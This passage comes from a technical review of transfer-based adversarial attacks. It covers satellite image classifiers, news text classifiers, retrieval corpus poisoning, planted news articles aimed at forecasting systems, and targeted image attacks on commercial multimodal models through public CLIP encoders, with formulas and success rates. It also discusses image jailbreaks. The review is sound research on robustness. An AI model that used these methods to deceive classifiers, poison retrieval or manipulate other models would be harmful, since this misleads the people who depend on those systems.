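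In their example, a ResNet-50 neuron averages about 0.25 with a standard deviation of about 0.2, so the target is about 2.2. Suppose the retrained layer gives this neuron a weight of 1 for "river" and −1 for "airport". Raising the neuron from 0.25 to 2.2 adds 1.95 to the river score and subtracts 1.95 from the airport score, enough to overturn many correct answers. The attack is untargeted because the attacker doesn't know the retrained weights and so can't choose which wrong label the classifier gives.

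The researchers computed one perturbation at 16/255 on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and added it to every overhead picture. A stronger version raises the values of 12 neurons at once, chosen because their values tend to vary together, but 12 random neurons did nearly as well.

They also attacked each victim with perturbations computed on the public models of other architectures. The table gives the four victims' average accuracy, calculated from the figures for individual models because some of the printed averages don't match them.

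| Attack | UCM | AID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 89.3% |
| One neuron, the public model the victim came from | 29.4% | 19.6% |
| One neuron, public model of another architecture | 62.8% | 46.2% |
| Twelve neurons, the public model the victim came from | 17.7% | 9.3% |
| Twelve neurons, public model of another architecture | 49.3% | 31.8% |

With 12 neurons, attacks using the wrong public model lowered the victims' accuracy by 43 points on UCM and 58 on AID. Using the right public model lowered it by another 32 and 23 points. Bai and colleagues describe the test with the wrong model as one in which the models share no architectural or training similarities. That is too strong, because all four victims and the models used to attack them were pretrained on ImageNet. The comparison is useful because it holds the pretraining data fixed and changes whether the attacker has the victim's weights.

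The comparison also changes the architecture, so the 23 to 32 points are probably an upper estimate of what the weights alone contribute. An attacker could have trained another ResNet-18 on ImageNet from a different seed, and attacks transfer well between such pairs on small photographs, but Bai and colleagues didn't test this case.

Shared weights did not always make the attack stronger. On AID, the one-neuron perturbation from a public ResNet-18 cut VGG-11's accuracy to 28.4%, while the one from VGG-11's own public model cut it only to 35.9%. A perturbation of 16/255 that works across architectures may lower accuracy partly by simply disturbing the image. Bai and colleagues did not measure how much, because they compared their attacks only with variants of their own method and not with a baseline such as random noise or a fixed drawn pattern.

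Freezing nearly all the weights also helps the attacker. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) tested more kinds of fine-tuning, though on general image tasks rather than overhead pictures. They trained 352 models from 21 public *backbones*, the pretrained networks that turn a picture into numerical features, using four fine-tuning methods and four data sets. They then compared about 20,000 pairs of surrogate and victim built from the same backbone.

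They also tried a simple *backbone attack*, which uses PGD to turn the backbone's output for the altered picture as far as possible from its output for the original. Its loss is

1 − cos( B(x′), B(x) )

where B is the backbone. The attack needs no labels and no fine-tuned surrogate. It did better than a query-based attack and often came close to a white-box one. Arakelyan and colleagues conclude that having the backbone's weights is about as useful to an attacker as knowing everything else about how the developers tuned the victim. If that holds for satellite models, keeping the fine-tuning data secret would protect a victim very little once an attacker had identified its backbone.

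### What each attacker needed to know

Xu and Ghamisi's attacker needed the victim's training images and labels but not its architecture. Bai and colleagues' attacker needed to know which public model the victim started from, but nothing about its task. The public model is often easier to guess than the training data. Bai and colleagues list five families of networks that overhead-image researchers commonly start from, and attacks based on a wrong guess still did a lot of damage in their tests.

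Three victim architectures appear in both papers, and their clean accuracies differ by less than four points. The table gives their accuracy under attack. The attacker's surrogate was a ResNet-18 in the third and fifth columns.

| Victim | Data set | Trained on the victim's data (Xu and Ghamisi) | Victim's own pretrained weights (Bai and colleagues) | Pretrained on ImageNet only (Bai and colleagues) |
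|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | UCM | 25.5% | 14.4% | 39.0% |
| VGG-11 | UCM | 26.6% | 28.3% | 37.6% |
| VGG-19 | UCM | 29.6% | 16.8% | 65.7% |
| ResNet-50 | AID | 6.2% | 6.8% | 20.0% |
| VGG-11 | AID | 12.6% | 16.1% | 19.5% |
| VGG-19 | AID | 15.4% | 8.9% | 47.4% |

The third and fourth columns are close, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to conclude that the victim's data are about as useful to an attacker as its weights. Xu and Ghamisi computed a new perturbation for each picture, whereas Bai and colleagues used one perturbation for all pictures, which is harder.

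The budgets may also differ greatly. Xu and Ghamisi set ε and the step size to 1 without giving the pixel scale. If pixels run from 0 to 255, five steps can change a pixel by at most 5 levels, which is very small. If the networks take rescaled values, as is common, one unit is about 57 levels. In either case, most pixels change by less than the limit because the method scales each step by its largest change.

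The fourth and fifth columns are a safer comparison, because they come from the same researchers and use the same attack and budget. A fair test of shared data against shared weights would keep the victims, attack and budget fixed and change only the surrogate. It would compare four surrogates: the victim's own public model, the same architecture trained from a new seed, a network trained on the victim's images, and a network trained on someone else's overhead images.

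### Ships and aircraft

Recognising a type of ship or aircraft is closer to an image analyst's work than naming a scene is. Liu, Wang and colleagues used two public sets drawn mainly from Google Earth in *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (2025). FGSCR-42 has 7,776 pictures of 42 kinds of ship, and MTARSI has 9,589 pictures of 20 types of aircraft, taken at varying resolutions, places and times. They trained six architectures on the same four fifths of each set and attacked pictures from the rest, counting only those every model had classified correctly.

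At every step, the attack blends a random rectangle of the surrogate's input picture with the same rectangle from another picture and averages the gradients over 25 such versions. It blends only a rectangle because blending whole pictures would blur the object. The attack also lowers the correct label's raw score directly, since the ordinary loss gives very small gradients when one score is far ahead of the others. A further term discourages fine-grained noise, which tends to work only on the surrogate.

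The table gives the average success rate on the five other architectures, with a limit of 16 on the change to each pixel.

| Surrogate | Attack | Ships | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | PGD | 36% | 7% |
| ResNet-34 | Local mixing | 92% | 90% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | PGD | 15% | 4% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Local mixing | 50% | 18% |

Every row for a given data set had the same models and training data, yet success on aircraft ranged from 4% to 90%, depending on the attack and the surrogate. The PGD results for aircraft probably exaggerate the contrast. Liu and colleagues took them from an earlier paper, in which PGD fooled the ResNet-34 surrogate itself only 76% of the time, whereas a well-tuned version should almost always succeed.

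Attack success also depended heavily on the surrogate. Attacks made with Inception-ResNet-v2 rarely fooled the other models on aircraft pictures, but attacks made with ResNet-34 fooled Inception-ResNet-v2 67% of the time.

### Perturbations that look like fog or cloud

Cloud and haze are common in satellite pictures, so an analyst might not notice a perturbation that resembles them. Zhuang and colleagues generate a fog pattern from Perlin noise, which computer artists use to draw clouds and smoke. They mix the pattern into the picture at 60% strength, then adjust it with the surrogates' gradients and smooth it after every step.

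The researchers trained eight architectures on 80% of each data set, starting from pretrained weights. They then attacked five of the eight, using the other three together as surrogates. The second data set, NWPU, has 700 pictures in each of 45 classes, and they left out the "cloud" class.

| Attack | UCM, average success on five victims | NWPU, average success on five victims |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM with momentum | 35.1% | 57.1% |
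| Best conventional attack (TI-FGSM) | 50.6% | 76.3% |
| Fog | 51.6% | 83.7% |

On UCM, the fog's small lead comes entirely from AlexNet and VGG-16, the two oldest designs. At least one conventional attack beat it on each of the other three victims. On NWPU, the fog beat every conventional attack on all five victims.

The fog attack has no limit on how much it can change each pixel overall, so these comparisons are not like for like. Mixing at 60% leaves the original picture with only 40% of its contrast. A dark pixel of 0.2 under fog of brightness 0.6 moves by 0.24, or 61/255. The adversarial part of the change is much smaller. The optimisation moves the fog pattern by at most 20/255, and the pattern supplies 48% of each final pixel, so it changes a pixel by at most about 10/255 beyond the effect of plain fog, ignoring smoothing. Plain fog at the same strength left most models with over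 90% of their normal accuracy, so the gradients account for most of the attack's success, though the loss of contrast probably makes them more effective.

*Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2024) reports similar levels of transfer with cloud-shaped perturbations. On UCM, the best surrogate, a ResNet-101, gave an average success rate of 47.9%. Transfer was generally higher on NWPU, which the paper suggests is because NWPU has more classes, making them harder to tell apart.

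Another possible explanation is the number of training pictures. Zhuang and colleagues' models were trained on 80 pictures per class from UCM and 560 per class from NWPU, which may have made the NWPU models more alike. This can't be the whole explanation, because Bai and colleagues' attacks also did more damage on AID than on the smaller UCM, and their surrogates had trained on neither.

Fog and cloud of this kind exist only in the image file. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (Mei, Lian and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes digital attacks, which change pixel values after the sensor captures the image, from physical ones, which change the target or the imaging process beforehand. Every attack described so far in this section is digital, so the attacker has to be able to alter the image between the sensor and the classifier. Printed or painted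 objects on the ground would remove that requirement.

### Weak transfer between change detectors

Some satellite image models compare two pictures of the same place taken at different times and label what the land was before and after any change. Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, tested six such models on four data sets. Altering only one picture could also spoil the labels for the other date. Under attack, a model could still find roughly the right changed areas but misidentify what had changed into what.

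Attacks were much weaker against the other models than against the one used to compute them. One reason may be that change detectors combine several outputs and each architecture does so differently, so an attack tuned to one model's final output may depend on how that model combines them. Yu and colleagues also describe their test as direct transfer, which suggests that they used no methods designed to improve transfer. Such methods made a very large difference for ships and aircraft, so this result is a poor guide to what a determined outside attacker could achieve.

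### Tests across sensors and data sets

None of these studies trained a surrogate on one collection of overhead images and attacked a victim trained on another, and none compared two sensors, seasons or regions. Bai and colleagues came closest to testing an attacker whose images differed from the victim's training data, but their attack relied on ImageNet pretraining that the attacker and victim shared.

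UCM and AID would allow a simple first test. Nine of their classes are nearly identical, including "beach", "river" and "storage tanks", and three more match under different names, such as "harbor" and "port". A researcher could train the surrogate on one collection and the victim on the other, and score the attack only on the matching classes. Comparing this surrogate with a second one, trained on separate pictures from the victim's collection, would show how much of any drop in attack success came from the change of source. Resizing AID's pictures to a common ground resolution, where their resolution is known, would then separate the effect of resolution from that of other differences between the collections.

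The networks in these experiments were also pretrained on ordinary photographs. Developers can instead start from a model pretrained on large amounts of satellite imagery. An attacker who downloaded the same model would have the victim's starting weights, already trained on overhead images. None of these studies measured how well attacks computed on such a model would transfer to the victim's classifier.

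## News text classifiers and search systems

Anyone can download millions of news articles and train a stand-in for a model that sorts or searches news, then use it to develop attacks on that model. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) found that attacks on text were drastically less effective against models with a different architecture or different training data. Newer attacks do better, succeeding 20% to 70% of the time when the target models were trained on the same news stories as the attacker's models. With separate training collections, success rates have ranged from under 1% to 55%.

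### Changing words instead of pixels

An attacker can brighten a pixel by 1/255 but can't make such a small change to a word like "striker". The surrogate's gradient still gives a direction that would raise its loss, but a step in that direction usually doesn't land on an actual word. Attackers therefore swap whole words for synonyms or insert phrases. Text models also differ in how they split up their input (*tokenisation*). Some split it into whole words, others into word fragments or single characters, so a change that alters one model's input a lot may barely alter another's.

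*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced TextFooler, a typical word-substitution attack. TextFooler normally queries the victim model, but an outsider can run the same steps on a surrogate. For example, the surrogate might label the invented headline "Club sells striker for record fee" as "sport" with a score of 0.90.

1. The attacker deletes each word in turn and records the score. Without "striker" it falls to 0.55 and without "club" to 0.70, so these two words matter most.
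2. The attacker tries synonyms for "striker". With "forward" the score is 0.75 and with "attacker" it is 0.60, so the attacker keeps "attacker".
3. The attacker does the same for "club". With "association", the "sport" score falls to 0.40 and the "business" score rises to 0.50, so the label changes.

The altered headline "Association sells attacker for record fee" is odd but still readable, though no perturbation budget guarantees this. A limit on the share of changed words doesn't restrict what the new words mean, and synonym lists ignore context. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) includes three altered news stories that fooled all 63 of the classifiers in the study. In one, lawmakers "contract" NASA's budget instead of cutting it, which is a harmless change. The others change the facts by turning President Bush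 into "Chairman Bush" and Nortel Networks into "Nortel Web".

### Classifiers trained on the same news stories

Yuan and colleagues trained their 63 classifiers on AG News, a public set of news stories on four topics, and on a set of film reviews. The classifiers differed in architecture, depth, tokenisation and initial word vectors (the lists of numbers that represent words). They attacked each model with PWWS, a greedy word-substitution attack similar to TextFooler, and tested 500 of the successful examples on the other models.

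On AG News, 40% to 45% of the examples transferred between models of the same broad type, about half the rate for PGD between ResNet-18 copies on small photographs. Only 19% transferred from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text in order, to the BERT family of large pretrained language models, while 36% transferred in the other direction. A difference in tokenisation reduced transfer most, by an average of 29 percentage points, while a difference in architecture reduced it by 20. With a second attack, a genetic algorithm, neither difference reduced transfer by more than 3 points.

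The researchers then changed the attack so that it no longer depended on any one text. Six of the models scored every training story before and after each possible synonym swap, and the researchers averaged the effect of each swap. This produced a ranked list of replacement rules that an attacker can apply to a new story without querying the victim model.

They also built a list without any model, from word counts in the training set. For a word w and a label z, they calculated

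A(w, z) = p(w, z) / (p(w) · p(z))

which is above 1 if the word appears with that label more often than chance. Suppose a set has 500 sport stories and 500 politics stories. "Match" appears in 18 sport stories and 2 politics stories, so A is 1.8 for sport and 0.2 for politics. "Contest" appears in 8 and 12, which gives 0.8 and 1.2. Replacing "match" with "contest" in a sport story removes 1.0 of association with the right label and adds 1.0 with the wrong one, for a total of 2.0. The attacker applies the swaps with the highest totals first.

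The table gives success rates on AG News, with up to 30% of the words changed.

| Attack | Average queries to the victim | All 63 models | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from word counts | 0 | 39.6% | 19.7% |
| Rules from six models | 0 | 69.0% | 33.0% |
| PWWS, run on the victim | 176 | 69.1% | 33.2% |
| Genetic algorithm, run on the victim | 381 | 82.4% | 65.5% |

Rules built from word counts alone were more than half as successful as rules from trained models. Using word counts is the text equivalent of shifting handwritten digits towards the other class's average, and the result suggests that much of the weakness comes from which words happen to appear with which topic in the training set. However, the comparison has no baseline of random synonyms, and replacing 30% of a story's words at random would probably cause some errors too. The six models that supplied the rules also appear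 to be among the 63 victims, which slightly inflates the 69.0%.

The researchers avoided that overlap when they repeated the experiment on a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. They tested the rules on three models that had played no part in making them. The rules succeeded 68% to 74% of the time with no queries, about as often as TextFooler did with 24 queries per text.

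All of these attackers had the victim's own training set. An outsider could count words in a news archive instead, but word associations change with the publisher and the year. Yuan and colleagues did not test how quickly the rules would become outdated.

### Separate collections for surrogate and victim

*Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) reports the fullest test with separate text collections. It covers four detection tasks (spam, sensitive information, disinformation and toxic comments) with two data sets each. The victim, a BERT model, was trained on one data set and the surrogate on the other. The attacker knew the victim's task but could not query the victim, and got one attempt per text.

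The surrogate was GPT-2, a public language model, with its weights frozen and a small classifier of about 1,000 weights added on top. To alter a text, the attack keeps the first half and has GPT-2 write a new second half. Before each new word, it nudges GPT-2's internal numbers in the direction that raises the surrogate classifier's loss. It then draws the word from a blend of the ordinary and the nudged predictions:

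p(word) ∝ p_ordinary(word)^(1−λ) · p_nudged(word)^λ

with λ = 0.97, so the nudged version dominates.

The table gives the results for two of the tasks, on 1,000 texts per data set. The victim models classified at least 95% of unaltered texts correctly. The rival attacks could query the victim model up to ten times per text.

| Task | Victim's collection | Surrogate's collection | Q-FAKER's success | Best rival's success |
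|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Assassin | Enron | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| Spam | Enron | Assassin | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Sensitive information | EDENCE | FAS | 54.6% | 4.1% |
| Sensitive information | FAS | EDENCE | 43.3% | 10.0% |

An attack that used separate data and no queries fooled the victim models about half the time when they were detecting sensitive information, and almost never in the other task. Na and colleagues say that the attacker's and victim's datasets were gathered independently in both tasks, but the two sensitive-information sets appear to be built from the e-mails of the energy company Enron, with labels for different topics. If so, the attack worked only where both datasets came from the same archive, as we would expect if it depends on a shared training distribution. With only two pairs of datasets, this could easily be a coincidence.

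Na and colleagues did not train a surrogate on the victim's own collection, so their results can't show how much training on a different collection reduced the attack's success. The closest comparison is with CT-GAT, a rival attack that had been trained on one of the toxic-comment sets. It beat Q-FAKER by 2.7 points on that set, and no rival beat Q-FAKER on the other seven.

The surrogate may also have contributed little. If λ were 0, GPT-2 would write an ordinary continuation without any influence from the surrogate. When the researchers varied λ on one toxic-comment set, raising it improved success only slightly. Much of the success on that set therefore came from replacing half the text, which any fluent writer could do. Human readers found that replacing the second half of a text rarely changed its correct label. For one sensitive-information set, they classified 82% of the rewritten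 texts correctly, compared with 84% of the originals. They rated how well the rewriting kept the meaning at 3.8 out of 5.

Inserted phrases have also transferred between models trained on different datasets. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) searched for short, natural-sounding phrases that change a classifier's answer when added to any text. Phrases transferred between two LSTMs trained on separate sets of film reviews lowered accuracy by 18% to 34%. Phrases transferred from an LSTM to a BERT model trained on the same reviews lowered it by 14% to 51%. The ranges overlap too much to show whether changing the data or the architecture weakens the attack more.

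None of these collections contains news. Even the disinformation pair consists of product reviews.

### Attackers with ten tries

*SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports higher success on news, but its attacker may try ten altered versions of each text on the victim and needs only one to work. The surrogates were four classifiers trained on the same data set. The attack combines them using several sets of weights, changes more words than the limit allows, and then restores the words that mattered least. It then picks the candidates that still fool the surrogates after a few more synonym swaps.

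On AG News, the attack fooled a BERT classifier 58.8% of the time, compared with 22.4% for Yuan and colleagues' rules under the same limits. It also fooled Llama 3 (38.7%), Mistral (41.6%) and GPT-3.5 (32.3%), general language models asked to classify the stories. These models do not seem to have been fine-tuned on AG News, so any similarity to the surrogates probably came from their general training data.

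These figures are hard to compare with Q-FAKER's because the attack had ten tries at each text. If only one of the ten versions worked for each text that eventually got past Llama 3, a single random try would succeed 3.9% of the time. If all ten worked, it would succeed 38.7% of the time.

### Shared news or shared pretrained models

Most developers of text classifiers fine-tune a public language model, so two news classifiers may share starting weights as well as training articles. Even if they started from different public models, those models may have been trained on the same web pages. RoBERTa, a common starting point, was pretrained on millions of news articles and a re-creation of GPT-2's web corpus.

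Yuan and colleagues' tables give rough evidence on this, since all their models were trained on the same news stories but started from different pretrained parts. The table compares surrogates with the same kind of pretrained part as the victim to the best group of surrogates with another kind.

| Victim's starting point | Transfer, same kind of surrogate | Transfer, best other kind |
|---|---|---|
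| Random word vectors | 45.7% | 48.1% |
| word2vec vectors | 47.2% | 48.9% |
| fastText vectors | 48.8% | 49.3% |
| GloVe vectors | 50.3% | 44.2% |
| ELMo | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| BERT family | 39.6% | 21.6% |

The first four kinds differ only in their initial word vectors, and sharing these made little difference. ELMo supplies a whole pretrained network, and sharing it raised transfer by 27 points. The BERT family gained 18 points, although its three members have separately trained weights. These gains cannot be credited to weights alone, because each group also shared a form of tokenisation, the factor that mattered most elsewhere in the study. Only the ELMo models read words and characters together, and only the BERT family read word fragments.

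The two models in Q-FAKER, GPT-2 and BERT, share no weights because they come from different developers and have different architectures. They still have general pretraining text in common, and Q-FAKER includes no surrogate that started from BERT.

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of shared news data. As with satellite images, a fair test would change only the surrogate, varying its public starting model and whether its training stories came from the victim's publishers or from others. Event extraction would need its own test, because the model turns each report into a structured record of who did what and where, rather than one label.

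### Search systems

In a search system, shared weights can matter less than one would expect. A *dense retriever* turns each query and each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and returns the passages whose embeddings score highest against the query's:

score = E_q(query) · E_p(passage) = ‖E_q(query)‖ · ‖E_p(passage)‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two embeddings. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, planted a few passages in a collection so that the retriever would return them for many different queries. The attack starts from an ordinary passage and replaces one token at a time, using the retriever's gradient to find the replacement that most raises the average score over a set of sample queries. The retriever and its training data stay the same, so this differs from data poisoning, although researchers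 call it *corpus poisoning*.

The table gives the results for 50 passages of 50 tokens each, computed on a public retriever called Contriever with queries from Natural Questions, a set of questions about Wikipedia. An attack succeeds if at least one planted passage is among the top 20 results.

| Where the researchers tested the passages | Success |
|---|---|
| Contriever, new queries from Natural Questions | 99.4% |
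| Contriever, general web questions | 95.3% |
| Contriever, financial questions | 94.1% |
| Contriever, searches for scientific citations | 76.1% |
| Contriever, searches for counter-arguments | 69.6% |
| Contriever after fine-tuning on web questions | Under 0.5% |
| Retrievers from other families | 0% |
| BM25, a keyword search method | 0% |

The attack worked even when the attacker's queries and passages came from a quite different subject area, but it needed almost exactly the target model's weights. It did not work well on the retriever fine-tuned from Contriever, whereas attacks computed on frozen public layers easily fooled satellite classifiers built on those layers. Fine-tuning also made the retriever harder to attack directly. A single passage fooled it on 0.5% of queries, compared with 84.2% for the original.

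Zhong and colleagues found that the passages worked so well on Contriever partly because the attack made their embeddings very long. No embedding can point towards every query at once, but a longer one scores higher for any query in roughly the same direction. When the researchers capped the length, the attack's success rate fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, while the share of ordinary queries that found the right passage fell only from 56.7% to 53.4%. We can learn little about how many weaknesses retrievers share from an attack that depends on embedding length.

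*SilentRetrieval* (2026), a newer attack, transfers much better. It computed its passages on one surrogate retriever and placed them among the top ten results 64.7% of the time on average across five others. The rate was 72.8% for DPR, whose design resembles the surrogate's, and 61.4% for ColBERTv2, which compares queries and passages token by token. Some of this success may come from ordinary relevance, since a passage that keeps the meaning of a relevant document would rank fairly high in any good retriever. Conversely, a weak surrogate can make a retriever look much safer than it is, according to *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026).

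The attackers in both transfer tests used ready-made retrievers. An outsider with a news archive could train a retriever on it, but neither test shows how well that would work.

### Systems that read the news

An attacker may not need a surrogate for systems that retrieve news articles and reason about them. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested three forecasting systems built on small open language models, using 500 questions with known outcomes and a collection of 17.4 million news articles. They added invented articles that supported one answer. Their simulated attacker could not see the model, the retriever or the users' queries.

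Five such articles moved 74% of eligible forecasts across the 50% line in one system. Five balanced articles on the same subjects moved 30%, so a substantial part of the effect came from adding any relevant text. Articles written by one company's model also worked on a forecaster built on another company's model (76%, compared with 32% for balanced articles). The publisher's name on an article made almost no difference.

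This kind of attack can transfer between models even if they don't share a flaw learned from similar data. The forecaster treated false reports as true, as a person with no other information might. Lu and Zhang found that a list of trusted publishers stopped articles from unknown sites, but only if the system could verify who had published them.

*ADMIT* (2025), which plants misleading passages in the evidence that fact-checking systems search, tested another natural safeguard, a fake-news detector trained on articles from outlets such as the BBC and on fake stories from flagged posts and fact-checking sites. The detector could not distinguish 500 planted passages from 500 genuine ones. The planted passages resembled the genuine evidence, while the detector had learned from a different kind of text. This mismatch in training data weakened the defense, just as it can hinder an attack.

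## Closed multimodal models attacked through public image encoders

GPT, Claude and Gemini are multimodal models, which take pictures and text and answer in text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights secret and reveal little about the training data, so an outsider can't copy one of these models or knowingly train on the same pictures. But the models are trained on much the same public web data as CLIP and other image encoders that anyone can download. In the strongest tests of 2026, pictures altered using those encoders made the newest commercial models describe the wrong thing more than half the time. Nobody has yet shown whether the shared web data explain why these attacks work.

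### How an encoder learns, and how an attacker uses it

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, its *encoding*, and the other turns a caption into a list of the same length. Training uses captioned pictures from the web and pushes each picture's encoding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. For a batch of b pairs, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, give a loss that amounts to

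L = −(1/2b) Σⱼ [ log( exp(s(xⱼ, tⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(xⱼ, tₖ)/τ) ) + log( exp(s(xⱼ, tⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(xₖ, tⱼ)/τ) ) ]

Here s(x, t) is the similarity between the encodings of picture x and caption t, and τ is a learned number that sets how much small differences in similarity count. The first term measures how well the model picks the right caption for each picture, and the second measures how well it picks the right picture for each caption. Suppose a batch holds pictures of a bus and a lorry with their captions, the matching pairs have similarity 0.3, the mismatched pairs have 0.1, and τ is 0.1. Each correct match then has a probability of e³/(e³ + e¹) = 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If training moves the similarities to 0.5 and 0, the loss falls to 0.007.

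Many open multimodal models join an encoder of this kind to a language model through a small connecting network, the *projector*. The language model receives only the projector's output, never the pixels. An attacker can therefore pick a target picture and look for a change δ, within the budget, that makes the original picture's encoding resemble the target's:

maximise over δ the average over surrogates of cos( f(x + δ), f(x_target) )

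The attack works on an unseen model if the same change also moves that model's encoding towards the target. In one example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), the original image showed a pizza and the target showed elephants. Given the altered image, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 all described elephants in their natural environment. That attack seems to use these models' responses, so it may not be strictly no-box.

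### Results on commercial models

Early attacks compared whole pictures and seldom fooled commercial models. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced M-Attack. At each of 300 steps, it randomly crops the picture, keeping at least half, then enlarges the crop and matches it to the target. M-Attack used three public CLIP encoders as surrogates, and removing this ensemble reduced its success by about 40%. Matching whole pictures gave the highest similarity on the surrogates but the worst transfer.

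The researchers measured success in two ways. In the first, the victim captions both the altered picture and the target picture, and a language model scores how similar the captions are. A score above 0.3 counts as a success. In the second, people label each target with keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake", and a language model counts how many match the victim's description.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces M-Attack-V2, which improves the attack by averaging the gradients of ten crops per step and adding other pictures similar to the target. The table gives success rates by the caption measure on 100 pairs of pictures.

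| Victim | Attack | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | M-Attack | 26% | 82% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | M-Attack | 11% | 46% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | M-Attack | 1% | 5% | 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra | M-Attack-V2 | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | M-Attack-V2 | 20% | 51% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | M-Attack-V2 | 20% | 69% | 94% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 described the target 97% of the time at 16/255. A fixed pattern like the drawn circles could not produce these targeted successes.

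The reported success rates are approximate. Under what appear to be the same settings, Zhao and colleagues report rates from 60% to 69% for GPT-6 Astra and from 58% to 76% for GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model. On 1,000 pairs, the rates were 53% for Astra, 52% for Sol, 61% for Luna and 88% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

People told to look for changes spotted only 42% of the altered pictures at 16/255 and 27% at 8/255.

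Measured success also depends on how strictly researchers judge it. M-Attack-V2 got GPT-6 Astra to match every keyword for only 20% of the pictures, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 48%. At the loosest keyword setting, an old attack that almost never worked still scored 13% to 17%, presumably because common words match by chance. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that four older attacks had no successes on six closed models at a caption threshold of 0.9.

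*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) raised the threshold to 0.5 and used 1,000 pairs per victim. Its attack also matches groups of small patches within the two pictures, and varies brightness and colour at each step so that the change doesn't depend on features specific to one encoder. The perturbation budget was 16/255. The five surrogates were three CLIP encoders, a small open multimodal model and DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures without captions.

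| Victim | M-Attack-V2 | Jia and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.3% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 81.2% |

The last three rows are the better guide to what an outsider could achieve, because Jia and colleagues tuned the attack's settings on six commercial models, including the first three in the table, and a no-box attacker could not do that. They then attacked five newer models in August 2026 and succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, compared with 75.0% on the six earlier ones. A separate attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) succeeded at similar rates, 60.8% on GPT-5.4 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7.

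Reasoning before answering didn't help the attacked models much. The original M-Attack fooled OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, 94% of the time, about as often as it fooled GPT-4o. M-Attack-V2 fooled o1's successor, o3, 98% of the time. In some cases o3 detected something odd in the picture, zoomed in on it and still described the target.

Cleaning up the picture first helps more. In Jia and colleagues' tests on six commercial models, JPEG compression lowered the average success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours lowered it to 60.5%. Zhao and colleagues tried diffusion purification, which adds noise to a picture and uses a generative model to remove it. The strongest setting cut M-Attack-V2's success on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 to between 6% and 8%, but at that strength the process comes close to generating a new picture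 and might lose fine detail that an analyst needs.

Zhao and colleagues also altered overhead images from PatternNet, a public collection, using the same targets. M-Attack-V2 succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-4o, 73% on Claude 3.7 and 97% on Gemini 2.5. Since the targets did not come from PatternNet, the test shows that an attacker can replace the content of an overhead image in the model's description, but not that an attacker could make a model mistake one kind of vehicle or building for another.

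### Image attacks that did not transfer

Two studies from 2024 suggested that attacks like these would fail. Both tried to make images that would get multimodal models to ignore their safety training. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* found almost no transfer between open models, and the other study independently found the same. Transfer partly succeeded only between models that started from identical weights and differed in the amount of further training. Even then, it failed between models trained in one stage and models trained in two.

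Gupta and colleagues offered an explanation in October 2025, extending their finding that perturbations added to activations seldom transfer between separately trained networks. They fed 100 small photographs to 16 open multimodal models and compared the models' activations at several points. Just after the projector, no two models had similar activations. In the last layer of the language model, however, activations were very similar between models built on the same language model. Gupta and colleagues therefore argue that an image acts on a language model much like a change to its activations, and that each projector delivers this change in its own form.

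They tested this by skipping the encoder and projector and computing the attack directly on the numbers that enter the language model. This attack did transfer between models whose numbers were aligned at that point. An outsider can't do this to a closed model, because its users send image files, not internal numbers.

Text attacks were much more successful. Attacks computed on two of the models transferred to the other 14 with success rates from 0% to 100%. They tended to work better when the source and target models shared a language model, while sharing an image encoder made little difference.

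The failures and the commercial results are compatible because the attacks optimise different things. The 2024 attacks backpropagated from the surrogate's target output through its language model and projector, so the image could depend on the quirks of both. M-Attack uses only the encoder and makes the image's encoding resemble that of a real picture. The victim's projector has learned to handle encodings of real pictures, so the attacker needs only the victim's encoder to respond similarly to the surrogate's. The first 2024 study also raised the possibility that its images may have had too much freedom, and that reliable transfer might need tighter constraints.

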